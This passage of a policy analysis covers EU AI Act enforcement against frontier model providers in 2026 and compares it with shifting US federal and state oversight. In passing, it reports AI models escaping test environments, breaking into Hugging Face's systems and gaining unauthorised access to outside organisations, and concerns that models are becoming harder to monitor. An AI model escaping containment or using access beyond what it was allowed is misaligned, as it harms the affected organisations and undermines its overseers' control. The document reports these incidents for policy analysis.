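| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests from 24 August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it | None |
| 93 | Require corrective measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine the provider | None |

The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

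The Commission can fine a company for refusing a request for information even if the company has broken no other rule, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. In practice, the Commission can first send a second request and then fine the company if it still does not answer, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Losing the EU market could cost a large developer far more than a fine. But a ban would also hurt the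 European businesses that rely on the model, so the Commission would probably impose one only as a last resort.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed them in an interview that Euractiv published two days later. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed them again at its midday press briefing on 1 September.

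There were two sets of questions. The first was for developers of the most advanced models and dealt with safety:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

The second set of requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Euractiv gives the figure of more than 30 for the copyright requests only, while TIC's en la Web seems to apply it to all the requests.

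Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received a request.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. He thought the requests meant that it now expected companies to have already checked whether their models posed systemic risk, written the necessary documents, appointed a representative in the EU, and either signed the code or found another way to comply.

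The safety questions closely follow the code's Safety and Security chapter, for instance on access for outside evaluators and on how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model. The frontier-risk experts who helped write the chapter therefore seem to have influenced what the regulator asked first. However, the summer's incidents alone would have given the regulator enough reason to ask about security.

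In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, but Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the incident under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the blog post, or if the Commission did not tell Parliament about it. Companies report incidents to the AI Office in confidence, so members of Parliament cannot easily check whether the reporting system works.

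### From questions to a possible investigation

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents themselves. Anthropic had also disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the AI Office considered the documents volunteered by the companies to be insufficient.

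*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. Google disclosed a similar incident on 18 September, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), but reports of these additional questions mention only OpenAI and Anthropic.

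On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had therefore not announced a formal investigation of any model provider by 6 December, four months after it gained its enforcement powers.

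An investigation would have to address the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it was a stretch to treat an escape as putting the model into service.

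An unnamed Commission official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But the official argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison shows why a regulator would want to act, but not whether the exemption legally applies. That depends on what the company was doing with the model, and an accident during a test does not obviously turn the test into a release.

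People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument seems more promising because Article 55 requires providers to address risks from a model's development, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a code that requires them to assess and protect models during development if they plan to release them. The Commission could therefore examine each company's risk management without having to show that the escape itself put a model on the market. It would still have to connect the tests to a model that the company had released, or planned to release, in the EU.

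### Whether the AI Office has enough people

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the enforcement powers took effect. If tens of models exceed the compute threshold, as Bertuzzi expected, the unit might have about one person per model. Companies must test their own models, so the unit does not have to test them all. But checking even one company's claim that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack takes specialists, time and computing power.

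The European Parliament and Council of the European Union wrote in the recitals to the Omnibus that the Commission should give the office adequate staff, money and equipment, including enough permanent employees with technical expertise. However, recitals are not binding, and the lawmakers made this recommendation subject to the EU's normal budget procedure.

The office has also found other sources of help. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler, and opened three channels for complaints. 高 explains that anyone can report a suspected breach of the rules the office enforces, while companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. People who work with AI providers can report wrongdoing through a confidential tool, the whistleblower channel that the drafters of the Safety and Security chapter had asked for.

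The companies have their own channel to the AI Office through the Signatory Taskforce, which the office chairs. The taskforce is an efficient way for a small office to explain an interpretation to all the signatories at once. It also gives companies a regular opportunity to influence what broad terms such as "state-of-the-art" mean in practice. The independent experts who wrote those terms have no equivalent role in it, because it is a body of signatories. The European Commission publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much it affects enforcement.

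### The experts' role after the code

The drafters' mandate ended with the final code in July 2025, and the Act gives them no part in enforcing it. The main formal role for frontier-risk experts is now on the scientific panel, which can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. According to Uuk, its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society. Both come from the frontier-risk community, but most of the panel may not share their views.

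The panel met Virkkunen in early October to discuss the incidents. According to Bot Mutiny, its members warned that leading developers were building more powerful models without adequate cybersecurity and safety practices. They also worried that many incidents might go unreported and that more capable models tended to drift further from their developers' goals.

Some of these concerns resemble questions the Commission later asked, such as how many incidents there had been. The meeting took place in about the same week that news of the questions emerged, so the panel may have influenced them. But the AI Office could easily have thought of them on its own after reading the companies' disclosures.

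There is no public record of the panel issuing a qualified alert by early December. An alert would have added little in these cases, because the AI Office already knew about the incidents. An alert would be more useful if a company had not disclosed a danger, but the panel would first need evidence of that danger. Under Article 91, the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf, but the Commission decides whether to do so.

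Rights groups also have a formal role in the Act's Advisory Forum. On 16 November, its members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology as one of two co-chairs for two years. She had criticised the third draft of the code for neglecting fundamental rights. The other co-chair, Catarina Santos Nunes, represents commercial interests. The forum discussed whether to work on AI companions or AI agents. It can only give advice, whereas an alert from the scientific panel can lead directly to an investigation.

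Some frontier-risk experts continue to apply pressure from outside. In November, Uuk reported on an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French AI safety centre CeSIA, supported by two members of Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The groups asked the Commission to follow its requests for information with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build its own capacity to check what companies report about their compute and test results, because the Act's most demanding duties still depend largely on the companies' own statements.

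## Whether EU law protected the experts' gains better than US policy did

The EU's rules for the most capable models have so far survived a Commission that wanted less regulation, American trade threats and an amendment to the Act. A similar American policy lasted less than fifteen months. A simple explanation is that the EU put its rules into a law, while the United States relied on an order that the next president could cancel. The timing is consistent with this, but Europe and the United States also had different politics and different industries to protect, and American policy changed direction again in 2026.

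### What the United States lost

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to make developers of very large models report their training plans, protections against theft and red-team test results to the government (Federal Register, 2023). The red-team tests covered whether a model made biological weapons easier to acquire or could replicate itself. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department set other criteria.

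The reporting rule was a smaller gain for frontier-risk experts than the AI Act. It required companies to report what they found, but not to reduce a risk or hold back a model.

President Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal the order, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. He did not need a vote in Congress to do so. The White House confirmed the revocation in a letter to Congress, which the U.S. House of Representatives published as *House Document 119-28* (2025).

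The US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the Commerce Department, lasted longer. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the government access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out some leading developers and did not provide for public reporting.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) said the centre would keep making voluntary agreements and testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but did not list loss of control. The centre would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which could easily include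 the AI Act.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the centre as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The testing did continue, which supports MacKenzie's view, but Carvao better describes what frontier-risk experts lost.

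### Why "collapse" is too strong a word

California and New York soon passed laws with the same threshold as Biden's order. California's law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain. The state must also review its definition of a frontier model by January 2027. The EU's law has no such deadline. Arizona legislators have proposed a bill with the same criteria as New York's RAISE Act.

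Trump tried to discourage such laws with another executive order on 11 December 2025. He also told his advisers to work with Congress on a federal law that would override state rules, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). By June 2026 there was a bipartisan draft that would temporarily override some of those rules, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Justice Department had also joined a lawsuit by xAI, but that suit challenged Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

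The federal government then returned to testing models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

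Ten days later, the Commerce Department nevertheless required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. It did this through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs permission to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. Anthropic disabled the models in response, and the department lifted the restriction on 30 June, less than three weeks later.

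OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request. The government approved a broad release in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, which strongly opposes the administration, considers Biden's rules small by comparison. The Foundation for American Innovation has very different politics, but its *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the result as an involuntary licensing system.

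"Collapse" therefore describes the federal reporting duty but not American oversight as a whole. By the summer of 2026, the US government was interfering with releases more directly than it had under the 2023 order.

| Instrument | Legal force | Who could undo it | What happened | What remains in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk tier | Binding, with fines | Parliament and the Council, after a Commission proposal | The Omnibus left its main duties alone | The duties, now enforceable |
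| Biden's order of October 2023 | Binding duty to report | The president | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Its threshold, in state laws |
| US AI Safety Institute | Voluntary agreements | The Commerce Department | Lutnick renamed it and changed its priorities | A testing centre without loss of control among its listed risks |
| California and New York laws | Binding | The state legislatures, or Congress by overriding them | Trump opposed state AI laws | California's law applies; New York's starts in January 2027 |
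| Trump's order of June 2026 | Voluntary on paper | The president | Agencies designed a framework | An order whose framework was still secret in October |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Binding on one company | The Commerce Department | The department withdrew them within three weeks | A precedent |

### Experts' influence or security politics?

The state laws most resemble what frontier-risk experts had wanted. They target the largest models, and California's, SB 53, requires companies to assess catastrophic risk. A year before SB 53 passed, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill many AI safety advocates supported. The experts had helped put the subject on California's agenda, but others also wanted the law, including Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 and called its threshold "an acceptable starting point".

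Their role in the June order is less clear. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* quotes Dean Ball, a former administration official, calling the order a "fairly major win for the safety contingent". Trump had abandoned an almost identical draft shortly before and signed this one after officials cut the testing period from 90 days to 30. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treats the order as a timid step by an administration in which supporters of rapid development still dominated.

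Both accounts leave room for some expert influence, but security concerns better explain the executive order's content. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* reports that the order was prompted by models such as Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves. The order covers only cyber abilities, and it gives the main decision to an intelligence agency instead of the civilian testing centre. If it had been written mainly to satisfy frontier-risk experts, it would probably have covered biological weapons and loss of control too.

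The export controls show even less sign of the experts' influence. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick referred to "diversion risks", the danger that a product will reach the wrong users, when he withdrew the controls. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

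Some critics suspected a political motive, because the Defense Department had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), said the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". But retaliation does not fully explain the government's actions, because it later made a request to OpenAI, which was not involved in that dispute. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have restricted Mythos.

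### The case for entrenchment

The best evidence comes from comparing measures that faced the same US administration. Trump could cancel Biden's order in a day, but he could not repeal California's law and could only threaten the states, support lawsuits or ask Congress to act. California's law still applied almost a year after his December order. Bullock, who analysed that order for the legal research group LawAI, found that the final version had the same legal problems he had identified in a leaked draft.

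There is a similar contrast within the EU. The Commission could withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive on its own because the directive had not yet become law, but it had to persuade both Parliament and the Council to postpone parts of the AI Act. If the rules for general-purpose models had been only Commission policy in 2025, the Commission could have dropped them much more easily.

A law also still applies when politicians lose interest in it. Lawmakers decided in 2024 that the Commission could enforce the model rules from August 2026. Enforcement could begin then without another vote, unless opponents won a majority to change the date. In the United States, anyone who wanted to restore the reporting duty after January 2025 had to persuade a hostile president or pass a new law.

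The third advantage is a permanent office with a legal mandate. The AI Office could use its new powers quickly because it already had staff, procedures and a code to refer to. The American order of June 2026 required several agencies to build a system within 60 days, using existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how they would pay for some of the work.

A mandate also limits what an office can do. The AI Act sets conditions on the Commission's powers and lets providers contest how their models are classified. In the United States, companies had to follow a framework that the public could not read. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and warns that it undermines safety.

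Executive action is much faster, however. On 2 August 2026, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels "the world's top AI regulator". By then the US government had already caused Anthropic to disable two models and delayed one of OpenAI's. Four months later, the EU had still not announced a formal investigation. Legislation protects a policy from sudden reversal, but it may leave a regulator too slow in an emergency.

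### The case against entrenchment

The Omnibus is the most obvious counterexample. Lawmakers used it to postpone the duties for high-risk uses, which were in the same law as the model rules, by up to 16 months. *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* links the amendment to two influential 2024 reports on Europe's fragmented market and weak competitiveness. Neither concern is specific to high-risk uses, so opponents could later use the same arguments against the model rules.

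Weakening the rules does not require a new law. The Commission could raise the compute threshold through a delegated act. The AI Office could accept weak evidence from companies or ask few questions, especially because its evaluation unit is so small. A company could leave the voluntary code and propose an easier way to comply.

Companies have continued to fight other EU technology laws after they passed. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that campaigns against corporate power, describes how large platforms challenged the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act in court. Critics also accused the platforms of "malicious compliance", meaning changes that technically followed a rule but defeated its purpose. SOMO puts the five largest American technology companies' spending on EU lobbying at more than €35 million in 2025. Both laws remained in force, which supports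 the case for entrenchment, but keeping them effective took continued work.

The EU's ability to enforce its rules also depends on what the US government permits. Under the June letter, Anthropic would presumably have needed a US licence to let European officials test Mythos, because they are foreign persons. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the secret US framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the AI Office could have a legal right to examine a model that its developer is not allowed to share. The EU could still keep that model off its market, but it would learn less about the danger.

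Finally, the rules may have survived because they required little change from the leading companies. Most had signed the code, and much of its Safety and Security chapter built on what they already did. If so, the law may have protected only duties that few powerful companies wanted to remove. This may have reduced opposition in Europe, but it is probably not the full explanation. Biden's reporting duty demanded less than the EU's rules, and President Trump still repealed it, as he had promised.

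### What the rival explanations predict

| Explanation | What it predicts | Does the record fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entrenchment | Laws survive hostile governments better than orders do | Mostly, but the EU postponed other duties in the same law |
| Low cost to leading companies | Cheap rules survive and expensive ones do not | Partly; Biden's cheap reporting duty disappeared |
| The politics of the government in power | Rules weaken when opponents of regulation take over | Yes for Biden's order, but the EU's model rules and California's law survived |
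| Protection of domestic companies | Governments regulate foreign developers and spare their own | Poorly; California and Washington restricted American companies |
| Visible danger | Even governments that dislike regulation act when models can cause serious harm | Yes in June 2026, but the EU's rules came earlier |

Entrenchment and visible danger together fit the record best, because they explain different periods. Entrenchment mattered most in the fifteen months between January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order, and April 2026, when Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do. In that time the US had no general reporting requirement for the largest models, while the EU completed its code and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Visible danger better explains the period after Mythos, when the US government became interested in testing again although no law required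 it.

The durability of the EU rules has so far had only a fairly mild test. No EU institution has publicly proposed repealing the systemic-risk tier since the Act passed, so nobody knows how well the tier would withstand a determined attempt. The US state laws have faced a more hostile opponent, but Congress could still override them.

Rules on discrimination have fared worse than rules on extreme risks in both the EU and the US. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, which cover uses such as recruitment, and the US government joined the lawsuit against Colorado's similar law. This is possibly because discrimination rules affect many ordinary businesses, while rules on extreme risks affect only a few developers. Some people who would otherwise oppose regulation also support the rules on extreme risks for national security reasons.

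### Rules, ideas and access

The rules the experts favored lasted best where legislatures had passed them. The EU has the most demanding version. In the United States, California and New York preserve some similar duties, but Congress could override them.

The **ideas** needed less legal protection. The 10^26 threshold reappeared in state laws after Biden's order was revoked, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Trump's order repeats some of its predecessor's tasks. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the new order is a sturdier basis for reviewing models because it creates a government benchmark for dangerous abilities. Ball objected that, because the benchmark is classified, researchers would not know whether the order covered the model they were training.

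Testing before release survived in Washington, but with a narrower purpose. Frontier-risk experts wanted tests to show whether a model was safe to release. An intelligence agency may also want to know how useful the model would be for its own operations, or which allies should receive it. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from attack.

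Of the experts' gains, their own **access** was the least secure. In Washington, a threshold set by the National Security Agency and an unpublished framework leave outside researchers little to comment on. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, wanted the civilian centre to lead the work partly because it was more transparent. Access is more formal in Europe, where the scientific panel has powers under the Act and outsiders can comment on proposed rules, as the Future of Life Institute did in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). But the Act guarantees only that the panel exists. The Commission chooses its members and could appoint people with different priorities.
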